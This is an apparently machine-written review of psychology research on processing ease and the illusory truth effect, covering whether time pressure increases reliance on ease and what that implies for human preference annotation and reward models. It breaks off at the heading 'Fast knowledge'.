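# Time pressure, cognitive load and deliberation in judgments based on processing ease

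## Processing ease, dual-process theories and preference annotation

Processing fluency, or processing ease, is how easy it feels to perceive, read or understand something. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and many experiments suggest that people judge text that is easy to process to be truer, and sometimes better, than text that takes more work. Some theories of judgment predict that this tendency grows when people are short of time, distracted or tired, and shrinks when they are motivated, accountable to someone or knowledgeable. At least one rival theory predicts that time pressure makes no difference, and experiments have produced conflicting results. The question matters in practice because companies that build AI systems pay people to compare pieces of AI-written text, often quickly, and train their systems on the answers.

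### Where the feeling of ease comes from

Repetition is the source of processing ease that psychologists have studied most. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, add structure that a reader has learned without trying, and features of the text itself. People identify a visually masked word more readily if they have recently seen it. After studying letter strings that follow a hidden grammar, they make out new strings from that grammar faster than strings that break it. Strong contrast between print and background, rhyme and coherence also make text easier to process. Readers notice the overall ease but are poor at telling its sources apart, so clear print can make a claim feel familiar.

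These differences also affect judgments. Reber and Schwarz found that people more often judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" to be true when the text contrasted strongly with the screen background. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that readers gave more credence to "Birds of a feather flock together" than to "Birds of a feather flock conjointly." Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, varied the complexity of texts and found that readers judged the writer to be less intelligent when the wording was needlessly complex, regardless of the original essay's quality. Processing ease statistically accounted for this effect.

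The evidence that concrete wording makes statements more believable is weaker. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people find "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" more believable than a version in which the play "is by" Dickens (both are false). With 46 participants, the standardised effect was 0.48 (the average difference between the two versions divided by the spread of that difference across people). Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online. They reported effects of 0.08 and 0.11 in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, neither clearly different from zero. Repetition gives far more dependable results, which is one reason so much of the research relies on it.

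Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, argue that people notice processing ease mainly when it differs from what they expected or from the ease of surrounding items. They cite an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which participants judged statements they had already seen, new statements, or a mix of both. The statements they had already seen seemed truer only in the mixed lists.

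### When ease is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting a statement because it reads easily is often reasonable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements a person has met before are true, that all of them now feel easy, and that the person calls 60 per cent of them true without knowing which are which. The share of correct answers is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, a little better than guessing. Trusting ease improves on guessing as long as more than half of the statements a person meets are true. Reber and Unkelbach think that likely because speakers mostly say what they believe, and because the pyramid of Cheops, for example, has one correct height and endless possible wrong ones, so the correct figure should appear more often.

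How likely an easily processed statement is to be true depends on which statements are counted. One of the paper's reviewers worked out an example that included all possible statements, of which only one in a thousand was true. True statements in this example were over 300 times as likely as untrue ones to become easy to process, yet an easy statement had only about a one in four chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that an individual judge has to deal only with the statements he or she has encountered. That seems fair for everyday conversation, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads mostly propaganda.

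In laboratory studies, half of the statements are usually true and half false, and repetition is unrelated to whether a statement is true, so ease carries no information about truth. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, point out that researchers do this on purpose, because a wrong answer is the clearest sign that someone relied on a feeling. Such experiments can therefore show whether people use ease, but they are a poor guide to how often this misleads people outside the laboratory.

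The link between ease and truth can also change. Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were true when printed in low contrast and false when printed in high contrast, giving feedback after each answer. Participants then judged new statements truer than repeated ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, even though all the statements now appeared in the same clear print. People seem to learn whether ease indicates truth or falsehood in a given setting.

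### How a truth-effect experiment works

The truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. It is also called the illusory truth effect or the truth-by-repetition effect (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated it in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. On three occasions two weeks apart, their participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. Some statements appeared on all three occasions, and ratings for these rose whether the statements were true or false. Ratings for the other statements did not change.

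Most later experiments fit into a single session. In the exposure phase, participants read several dozen trivia statements. They often get a cover task, such as guessing whether a man or a woman wrote each one, so that they read attentively without considering whether the statements are true. They then do a filler task, perhaps five minutes of non-verbal puzzles. In the judgment phase, they see the old statements mixed with an equal number of new ones, and either call each one true or false or rate its truth on a scale. Different participants read different sets in the exposure phase, so each statement is old for some people and new for others. This prevents the old statements from being more plausible to begin with.

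The truth effect is measured as a difference score. A participant who calls 60 per cent of the repeated statements true and 50 per cent of the new ones has a truth effect of 10 percentage points. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment with similar figures, in which 71 students called statements true 58.7 per cent of the time if they had read them half an hour earlier.

Remembering a claim can't fully explain why repetition makes it seem true, though people may count having heard it before in its favour. Begg and colleagues told participants that every statement from a male source was true and every statement from a female source false, or the other way round. Participants later still called the "false" old statements true more often than new ones. Apparently they had lost track of the source, but the statements still felt easy to process.

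### What a moderator is

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect. To test whether time pressure moderates the truth effect, an experimenter hurries some participants but not others, and compares the two groups' difference scores. Statisticians call a difference between differences an interaction. The invented figures below show what does and does not count as one.

| Condition | Repeated statements called true | New statements called true | Truth effect |
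|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Time limit, haste moderates the effect | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Time limit, haste only makes people say "true" more | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The middle row shows an interaction of 8 points. In the last row, hurried people accept more statements, both repeated and new, but the truth effect does not grow. An experimenter who looked only at the repeated statements would see a rise of 10 points and might wrongly attribute it to greater reliance on ease. Interactions are also harder to detect than simple effects because they combine the sampling error of two difference scores, so a small experiment that finds no moderation is only weak evidence against it.

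### Why haste might matter

The prediction that people rely more on ease when they are rushed comes from dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a quick, undemanding kind and a slow, effortful kind. The theory most relevant to the truth effect is the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken developed to explain persuasion. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes systematic processing as careful attention to all the available information, and heuristic processing as using a conspicuous cue with a well-learned rule, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength".

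In the model, people prefer the less effortful route, other things being equal, but they also want a certain degree of confidence in their judgment, called the sufficiency threshold. Someone who wants to be 80 per cent sure, and feels 85 per cent sure after a glance at the author's credentials, stops there. Someone who feels only 60 per cent sure examines the arguments, provided that time, attention and knowledge allow it. Systematic processing thus requires both the ability and the motivation to think. In Chaiken's (1980) experiments, people with a high stake in an issue based their opinions on the content of the message, while people with little at stake relied on simple rules about the communicator.

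Later researchers treated processing ease as another cue of this kind, with a rule such as "if it reads easily, it is probably true". On this reading of the model, time pressure and cognitive load (the demand a second task places on working memory) should enlarge the truth effect. Accuracy goals and accountability should shrink it by raising the confidence people want before they stop evaluating a claim.

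The prediction is not strict. Chaiken and Ledgerwood allow the effects of the two kinds of processing to add together, in which case ease could keep all its influence even when a person thinks hard. People who are motivated to defend an opinion or please an audience, rather than to be accurate, may think at length but selectively. Slow thinking also requires relevant knowledge, and a participant who knows nothing about a statement has little to retrieve, with or without a time limit.

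Default-interventionist models describe the order of events more exactly. Evans and Stanovich (2013) adopt one in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, proposing that fast, autonomous processes produce a default answer and that slower reflection may or may not intervene. Other dual-process theorists propose that the two kinds of thinking run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich distinguish reflection by its heavy use of working memory, which it needs to consider hypothetical possibilities. Applied to the truth effect, a statement that is easy to process would prompt a quick "true", and a person with enough time and free working memory might then recall a fact that overturns it.

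Evans and Stanovich warn against assuming that bias always comes from fast thinking and correct answers always come from slow thinking. De Neys goes further in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticising the common assumption that people can reach some answers only through deliberation. If relevant knowledge can shape the first answer, removing the time to reconsider it may reduce accuracy very little.

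### Why haste might make no difference

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, explain truth judgments without a separate slow route. They propose that a statement seems true when it activates many coherent associations in memory. For example, someone who reads for the first time that the Roe River flows into the Missouri may have a few scattered associations with the Missouri and none with the Roe. Reading the sentence links the two rivers in memory, so the link already exists at the second reading. Knowledge works in the same way, since a familiar fact activates a dense set of coherent associations, while a claim that contradicts what a person knows activates some that conflict.

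On this account, a repeated statement would still feel easy to process, but the ease would be a by-product of the coherent associations and would not itself produce the judgment. Because repetition and knowledge act through one associative process, there is no slower, knowledge-based check for a deadline to interrupt, and the truth effect should be about the same size with or without time pressure. This prediction holds only if participants have time to read the statement and there are no outside cues, such as a named source, for unhurried participants to consider.

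Unkelbach and Rom reported five experiments in support of the theory. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, have since extended it to claims that people never read but could infer from claims they did read. A network of linked ideas can explain that result, but familiarity with a particular string of words cannot easily do so. Neither set of findings establishes what happens under a deadline, which would require an experiment that imposes one and tests for the interaction.

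### Preference annotation and reward models

Preference annotation is paid work in which people say which of two or more AI outputs is better. A crowdworker, typically someone who does short tasks through an online platform, reads a request and two answers, and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model gives each output a score, *r*. The predicted probability that people choose output A over output B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so A has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal and about a 73% chance if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

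A bias that most annotators share does not cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as individual errors largely do. If two answers are equally good and annotators choose the one with more familiar wording 53 times in 100, they show a small typicality bias. It would be too small to notice in one worker's choices, but over 10,000 comparisons it is about six standard errors away from an even split. A reward model that fits the data will score the familiar wording about 0.12 points higher, even though the answers are equally good, and further training then pushes the language model towards such wording. Annotators also see the outputs side by side, and this kind of contrast makes processing ease noticeable, although judging the quality of a long answer is a different task from judging whether one line of trivia is true. If the heuristic-systematic prediction carries over to this work, tight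 time limits and payment per task should increase the 3-percentage-point bias. If the referential theory is right and carries over, they should leave the bias roughly unchanged and lead to careless choices instead.

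## A choice model that separates haste, noise and reliance on ease

Suppose hurried annotators choose a worse but more readable answer more often than unhurried annotators do. Ease may influence them more strongly, they may miss part of the difference in quality and so let ease decide more of their choices, or they may make more random mistakes. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, describe the same ambiguity in choices between gambles. If people pick the riskier gamble 40% of the time when unhurried and 45% when hurried, they may have become less cautious, or they may be making more random errors, which push any choice rate towards 50%. In the paper's two experiments, time pressure made choices less consistent but did not systematically change people's attitude to risk.

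### Quality weight and ease weight

A simple model keeps these explanations apart. When a judge compares outputs A and B:

P(choose A) = s(*q* × quality difference + *e* × ease difference)

Each difference is A's value minus B's, and s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The reward-model formula uses the same function to turn score differences into probabilities. The number in the brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. The quality weight, *q*, sets how strongly a difference in actual quality affects the choice, and the ease weight, *e*, sets how strongly a difference in processing ease affects it.

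Statisticians call that formula the Bradley-Terry model. The only change here is that each output's score is *q* × quality + *e* × ease. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this version to Springall (1973), who treated a competitor's score as a weighted sum of measured features. A researcher who had measured the quality and ease of each output could estimate *q* and *e* from annotators' choices, using ordinary logistic regression on the differences in quality and ease between the two outputs in each pair.

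*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same form to describe typicality bias. The reward is an output's true usefulness plus α times the log-probability that a base model (a language model before preference training) assigns to that output. The log-probability stands in for typicality, so α acts as an ease weight. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate that α is above zero in real preference data.

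### Four ways a careful judge could change

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A careful judge with *q* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 sees two kinds of pair. In a conflict pair, A is better by one unit and B is easier by one unit, so the log-odds for A are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and A wins 82% of the time. In an equal-quality pair, the texts differ only in ease, by one unit, so the log-odds for the easier text are 0.5 and it wins 62% of the time. The table shows how four changes would affect these results.

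| Judge | *q* | *e* | Better text wins conflict pair | Easier text wins equal-quality pair | *e*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.25 |
| Ease counts for more | 2 | 1.25 | 68% | 78% | 0.625 |
| Quality counts for less | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Pure noise | 1 | 0.25 | 68% | 56% | 0.25 |
| Felt difference in ease shrinks | 2 | 0.25 | 85% | 56% | 0.125 |

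Taken most literally, "hurried people rely more on ease" means that the ease weight rises. A deadline might instead lower the quality weight by leaving no time to check a calculation, while the effect of ease stays the same. Pure noise halves both weights, as might happen when a tired annotator loses track of which answer was which.

Haste could shrink the felt difference in ease by making both texts feel like hard work. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) suggests a similar explanation for why familiarity had slightly less influence on hurried judgments of news headlines.

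If an experimenter used only conflict pairs and the better text's win rate fell from 82% to 68%, they could not tell whether ease had gained influence or the judge had become noisier. With only equal-quality pairs, a fall in the easier text's win rate from 62% to 56% could mean more noise or a smaller felt difference in ease. The experimenter also could not detect a halved quality weight with these pairs, because the easier text would still win 62% of the time.

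Using both kinds of pair solves the problem, because each combination of win rates in the table fits only one combination of weights. The log-odds on the equal-quality pair give *e*, and the log-odds on the conflict pair give *q* − *e*. For the careful judge these are about 0.5 and 1.5, so *q* is about 2.

Separating haste, noise and reliance on ease takes a lot of data. An experimenter needs about 1,000 independent choices in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 56%, but only about 130 for the same chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 78%. Small experiments are therefore much better at detecting a large increase in reliance on ease than at distinguishing the alternatives.

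### What choices alone cannot reveal

The weights have meaning only relative to the amount of random error. As *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) explains, multiplying all the weights and the amount of random error by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Halving both weights therefore has the same effect on choices as doubling the noise. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise lowers the chance that annotators label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

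This makes the "quality counts for less" row harder to interpret. If a hurried judge's ease weight doubled to 1, the quality weight stayed at 2 and the noise doubled, the win rates would again be 62% and 62%. We can tell from choices that ease has gained influence relative to quality, but not whether the ease weight rose or the quality weight fell.

Choices alone also cannot separate the weight a judge gives to a difference from the size of the difference the judge perceives. An annotator who notices half of the errors in an answer may choose the same way as one who notices all of them but cares half as much about each. To find out whether haste reduces the felt difference in ease, researchers would need another measure, such as asking people how easy each text was to read.

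Haste could change the relative weights through the order in which people consider information. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* examines choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Participants who tended to consider the amount before the delay did so even more under time pressure, and they chose the larger, later sum more often. Ease might similarly come first when people judge text, because they feel it while reading, whereas checking a claim usually takes longer. This is only an analogy, and it would need to be tested for text.

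### Noise and guessing

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of a careless annotator. In one, carelessness shrinks every difference in score, as in the "pure noise" row. In the other, the annotator judges some pairs properly and flips a coin for the rest. If the careful judge flipped a coin for half of the pairs, the better text would win the conflict pair 66% of the time and the easier text would win the equal-quality pair 56% of the time, almost the same as under pure noise.

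Pairs with an obvious answer distinguish a judge with halved weights from one who flips a coin for half of the pairs. If A is four units better than B and equally easy to read, the first judge still chooses A 98% of the time, while the second chooses it only 75% of the time. This fits Liu and colleagues' advice that the test questions used to monitor annotators should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions.

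Neither model has a term for ease, however, and checks for noise can miss a consistent bias. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often they give the same answer. Someone who always picked the easier text would get a perfect score. If the judge answers independently each time, raising the ease weight in the illustrative model from 0.5 to 1.25 increases agreement on repeated pairs of equally good texts from 53% to 65%, which makes the more biased judge look more reliable.

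### Which output a reward model ranks first

A reward model that fits these choices well will give each output a score of *q* × quality + *e* × ease. A better output then beats an easier one only if its lead in quality is greater than *e*/*q* times the other's lead in ease. The ratio *e*/*q* is the amount of quality that one unit of ease can offset. Economists do something similar when they fix the weight on cost at −1, which turns the other weights into amounts of money, as *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains.

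Suppose A is better by 0.4 units and B is easier by one unit. With the careful judge's weights, A scores 0.3 points higher. If the quality weight halves, B leads by 0.1, even though the ease weight has not changed. If the ease weight rises to 1.25 instead, B leads by 0.45. Pure noise halves both weights, which shrinks A's lead to 0.15, but A stays ahead because the ratio of ease weight to quality weight is still 0.25.

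Sun and colleagues point out that only the order of the scores matters when a developer generates several outputs and keeps the best. Uniform noise then does no lasting harm if there is enough data, but the data can be expensive. For the conflict pair in the table, pure noise roughly triples the number of comparisons needed to separate the win rate from 50% by the same number of standard errors. With a fixed budget, the reward model will make more ranking mistakes.

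*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that more data does not correct a shared bias. The derivation by Sun and colleagues helps explain why. They obtain the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that annotators' errors vary randomly, with the same distribution for every pair. A preference for easy text that most annotators share breaks that assumption. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the problem more generally, saying that reward models learn surface cues because those cues predict which response annotators chose.

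### When the size of the reward matters

When developers train the language model on the reward, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The size of the reward differences then matters as well as their order. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give the ideal result of such training:

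new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose the starting model produces the easy text B ten times as often as the better text A, and β is 0.5. The careful judge's choices give A a reward lead of 1.5, which multiplies its odds by about 20, so the trained model produces A twice as often as B. Pure noise cuts the lead to 0.75 and the multiplier to about 4.5, so the trained model still produces B more than twice as often as A. The reward model ranks A above B in both cases, but after noisy annotation the lead is too small to reverse the starting model's 10-to-1 odds in favor of B.

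Noise also weakens the push towards easy text when outputs are equally good. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, training raises the starting probability of each such output to the power 1 + α/β and then rescales the results. If α and β are both 0.5, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Halving α reduces the ratio to about 2.8.

Real training may depart from this ideal because, as Jia and colleagues note, practical algorithms often normalise rewards and limit the size of each update. An algorithm that divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread could cancel much of a uniform reduction. Even so, when Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, changing the reward scale and the penalty clearly affected the results. They compared ratios of reward difference to β of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Performance levelled off much earlier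 at higher ratios, while lower ratios slowed learning and led to a lower final score.

### Discrimination and response bias

Most truth-effect experiments show one statement at a time, so their version of the model needs a constant, *c*:

P(answer "true") = s(*c* + *q* × truth + *e* × ease)

If truth is coded as +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one, *q* measures discrimination, which is how well a judge tells true statements from false ones. The constant measures response bias, the judge's overall lean towards one answer. Sultan and colleagues used a similar regression for news headlines and found that a six-second time limit reduced discrimination without changing the overall response bias.

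Repetition raises belief in true and false statements alike, so ease acts as a response bias that varies from statement to statement. The truth effect measures this bias, and it can stay the same while participants get worse at telling true statements from false ones. When participants know almost nothing about the trivia, their judgments resemble choices between texts of equal quality, and the experiment provides little information about *q*.

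In preference annotation, the constant might represent a habit of choosing the output on the left. Developers can balance that out by randomising the positions, but this doesn't balance out a preference for easy text, which doesn't depend on position.

In this model, the size of the truth effect in percentage points also depends on how often participants answer "true" overall. Suppose participants can't tell true statements from false ones, and repetition adds 0.5 to the log-odds of answering "true". If they call 50% of new statements true, they will call 62% of repeated ones true, a truth effect of 12 points. If a deadline makes them call 82% of new statements true, they will call 88% of repeated ones true with the same ease weight, a truth effect of 6 points. The effect appears to halve because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near the top of the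 scale, so a test for moderation should also compare the conditions in log-odds.

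## Time pressure

When researchers set deadlines in truth-effect experiments, the effect did not grow. Those who expected it to grow had some evidence from other kinds of judgment. Under a deadline, people seem more easily swayed by whether an argument's conclusion is believable, and more inclined to guess that a city they have heard of is larger than one they have not, though both findings are more complicated than they first appear.

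### Belief bias in reasoning

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested it in 2005 with syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. In "All birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; so penguins are birds", the conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow other animals to lay eggs too. In "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk", the conclusion is false but does follow. Someone judging only the logic should reject the first argument and accept the second.

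Participants showed substantially more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions when they had to respond within 10 seconds than under standard conditions. Evans and Curtis-Holmes had predicted this from a dual-process account, in which a fast process that favours believable conclusions competes with a slower analysis of the logic, and a deadline mostly hampers the slower analysis.

Part of such a rise could occur even if people gave believability no more weight. Suppose validity moves the log-odds of accepting an argument up or down by 1, and believability moves them up or down by 0.5. People would then accept believable conclusions about 20 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones. If time pressure removed the effect of validity and changed nothing else, the gap would grow to about 24 points.

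Later experiments have not always matched the 2005 result. In *Reasoning under time pressure*, Evans, Handley and Bacon studied inferences from "if... then" statements. People drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, even when told to assume that the statements were true, but time pressure did not strengthen this tendency. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde measured people's accuracy separately from their overall willingness to accept a conclusion. Believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms, but not under time pressure or among participants with low cognitive capacity. At least one effect of belief on reasoning therefore seems to require time and mental effort.

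### The recognition heuristic

People who use the recognition heuristic infer that, when they recognise only one of two things, the recognised one scores higher. For example, someone who has heard of Munich but not of Herne would guess that Munich has more inhabitants. In *A matter of time*, Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2012) compared people who had two seconds for each such judgment with people who had no time limit. The group with the limit used the heuristic more often and relied less on their other knowledge.

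This result is closer to the prediction about processing ease, because recognition, like processing ease, is a by-product of having met something before. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, in *Fluency Heuristic*, point out that recognition comes to mind automatically, before other knowledge has been retrieved. A short deadline could then keep people from retrieving that knowledge without affecting recognition. They also found that when people recognise both names, they tend to favour the one that comes to mind more easily, especially when they answer fast. But fast answers are not necessarily hurried, since a large difference in ease may itself make a choice quicker.

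Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl (2010), in *Think or blink*, found that people unexpectedly relied on the recognition heuristic more when asked to deliberate than when asked to go by intuition. Following one cue and ignoring the others may itself be a deliberate strategy. A later paper, *On the role of recognition in consumer choice*, describes the heuristic as most common when a task gives people a reason to save effort. A deadline gives them such a reason, but an instruction to be intuitive may not.

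The city task also differs from a truth-effect experiment in that time pressure can keep people from using what they know. People often know something useful about a city, such as whether it has a major airport or a football team, but may need a moment to recall it, whereas they usually have nothing to recall about obscure trivia.

### Three experiments on the truth effect

In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) set out to show that time pressure increases the truth effect. They took their hypothesis from the heuristic-systematic model because the referential theory had not yet appeared when they began. In an unpublished 2011 study, Nadarevic and Rinnewitz had asked participants to judge statements either intuitively or carefully, and the instructions made no difference to the truth effect. But participants may have ignored those instructions, which is harder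 to do with a deadline.

In the first experiment, 70 participants at the University of Mannheim read 80 obscure statements, such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal", and guessed whether a man or a woman had come up with each one. After a five-minute filler task, they judged 40 of these statements and 40 new ones. Each statement was on the screen for three seconds before the options "true" and "false" appeared. One group then had 650 milliseconds to press a key. The other group had no time limit and was told to think carefully.

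The deadline worked, since hurried participants took 346 milliseconds on average and unhurried participants took 2,327. But hurried participants called 62.2% of the repeated statements true, and unhurried participants 60.7%. The truth effect was about 10 percentage points overall and did not differ reliably between the groups. The effect had not hit a ceiling, because hurried participants could have called many more of the repeated statements true.

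This first experiment had two weaknesses. Participants knew so little about the statements that they called more of the false ones true (61%) than of the true ones (52%), so the unhurried group had no useful knowledge to draw on in its extra time. Everyone also had the same three seconds of reading time, so a fast reader could have reached a judgment before the options appeared, and hurried participants could have read faster to give themselves more time.

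For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people and excluded one after a program crash. They also added easy statements, which more than 80% of people had classified correctly in a pretest. Participants now heard every statement through headphones, so they could not read faster. The hurried group had 1,000 milliseconds from the end of the recording to answer, while the other group had to wait at least that long before answering. If knowledge works as a slow check on ease, the deadline should have enlarged the truth effect at least for the easy statements.

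The deadline did not reliably change the truth effect for either easy or difficult statements. The effect was smaller for easy statements, as one would expect if people use what they know. Hurried participants answered "true" more often overall (56% of the time against 52%), but they did so for both new and repeated statements, which is a shift in response bias rather than a greater reliance on ease.

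The preregistered third experiment addressed the remaining objections. A fixed deadline may be too short for slow people and too long for fast ones, so each hurried participant got a personal limit. The computer timed 20 unhurried judgments and set the limit at the 20th percentile of those times, so participants had to answer faster than they had on 80% of those trials. The limits averaged 783 milliseconds. All participants also read a message about the importance of accuracy and learned that they would get performance feedback at the end.

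The repeated statements in this experiment were paraphrases, so that nobody could recognise one from its opening words and answer early. A participant might read "Among 85-year-olds, 20% are affected by Alzheimer's" and later hear the same claim in different words. The researchers also included statements that contradicted something participants had read, such as "Galileo discovered gravity" after a sentence crediting Newton. Participants found the paraphrases truer than new statements but did not find the contradictions truer, which suggests that they were listening to what each sentence said. The pandemic closed the laboratory before the researchers reached their target of 148 participants, leaving 98 for the analysis.

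| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 149 | 98 |
| Deadline | 650 ms | 1,000 ms | 783 ms on average |
| Average response time, deadline / no deadline | 346 / 2,327 ms | 424 / 1,370 ms | 337 / 2,206 ms |
| Called true, repeated / new statements | 61% / 51% | 57% / 52% | 59% / 48% |
| *p* for deadline × repetition | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Bayes factor for no increase | 3.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

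The response times for the second experiment leave out the one-second wait in the unhurried group. All the rates of answering "true" are fairly close to 50%, so measuring the effect in percentage points is unlikely to have hidden an interaction.

### How strong the null result is

A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups' truth effects at about 9 percentage points in the first experiment, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. The first experiment by itself could easily have missed an increase in the truth effect from 10 points to 18, but the second and third would probably have detected it.

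Nadarevic and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The pooled data from all three experiments were about 16 times as likely under the hypothesis that time pressure has no effect on the truth effect as under the hypothesis that time pressure increases it. The conclusion held when the researchers assumed increases of different sizes.

However, this one-sided comparison set "no effect" against "an increase" and left out the possibility that time pressure reduces the truth effect. The pooled standardised effect was slightly smaller under time pressure (0.45, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.61) than without it (0.54, 0.38 to 0.70), but chance could easily produce this difference. The figures are also compatible with a true increase of about 0.1, but not with the large increase the researchers had hoped to find.

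Evidence from the wider literature is less direct but similar. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable difference between experiments that allowed five seconds or less for each judgment and those that let participants set their own pace.

### Whether haste weakens the feeling of ease

Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that differences in processing ease shrink under time pressure, which could explain why the truth effect did not grow. In the first experiment, unhurried participants judged repeated statements 594 milliseconds faster than new ones, while hurried participants judged them only 45 milliseconds faster. Hurried people might therefore give ease more weight and still show the same truth effect, because repeated and new statements differ less in ease.

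Some of the drop from 594 to 45 milliseconds was inevitable, though, because a group that answers in about a third of a second cannot have a half-second advantage. Expressing the advantage as a share of the time spent on new statements makes the groups easier to compare.

| | Speed advantage of repeated statements, no deadline | Speed advantage of repeated statements, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 594 ms (23%) | 45 ms (12%) |
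| Experiment 2 | 127 ms (9%) | 55 ms (12%) |
| Experiment 3 | 312 ms (13%) | 24 ms (6%) |

On this measure, time pressure roughly halved the advantage in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The second experiment is hard to interpret because unhurried participants could do much of their thinking during the compulsory wait. Response times are also an indirect measure of ease, because participants had already read or heard each statement when the clock started. The times mostly reflect how quickly they decided and pressed a key. None of the experiments included a question about how easy the statements felt, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

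### What a deadline could change inside a judgment

Diffusion models use response times in a more principled way. In these models, a true-or-false judgment is a noisy running total of evidence that starts between a boundary for "true" and a boundary for "false". The person answers when the total reaches either boundary. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (Stump, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to the judgments of 75 people who had first read the statements 10 minutes or a week earlier. Repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster, moved the starting point closer to "true", and shortened the time people spent on steps other than the decision, such as taking in the words. All three effects weakened over the week.

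In a second experiment, 81 participants judged one-word answers to questions they had seen before. When Stump and colleagues modelled only the time spent on the answer, repetition still gave "true" a head start but no longer made evidence build up faster. The faster build-up returned when they included the time spent reading the question. People may therefore begin to weigh a claim before they have finished reading it.

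A deadline could increase the effect of a head start and reduce the effect of a faster build-up of evidence. Hurried people settle for less evidence, which amounts to moving the boundaries closer together. A head start of the same size then covers more of the distance to "true", while a faster build-up has less time to make a difference.

Suppose the running total for a new statement starts midway between the boundaries and has no drift, so people call half of the new statements true. In this invented example, each boundary is 1 unit from the midpoint, the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and repetition adds a drift of 0.2 and a head start of 0.1 towards the "true" boundary. The drift alone would raise the share of repeated statements called true from 50% to 60%, the head start alone would raise it to 55%, and both together would raise it to about 65%. If a deadline halves the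 distance to the boundaries, the drift alone gives 55% and the head start alone gives 60%, but both together still give about 65%.

A steady truth effect could therefore hide two changes that cancel out. This is only a possibility, because Stump and colleagues varied the delay after the first reading, not the time people had to answer. It also depends on the head start staying the same size when the boundaries move. Testing it would require fitting the model to judgments made with and without a deadline.

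### Fast knowledge

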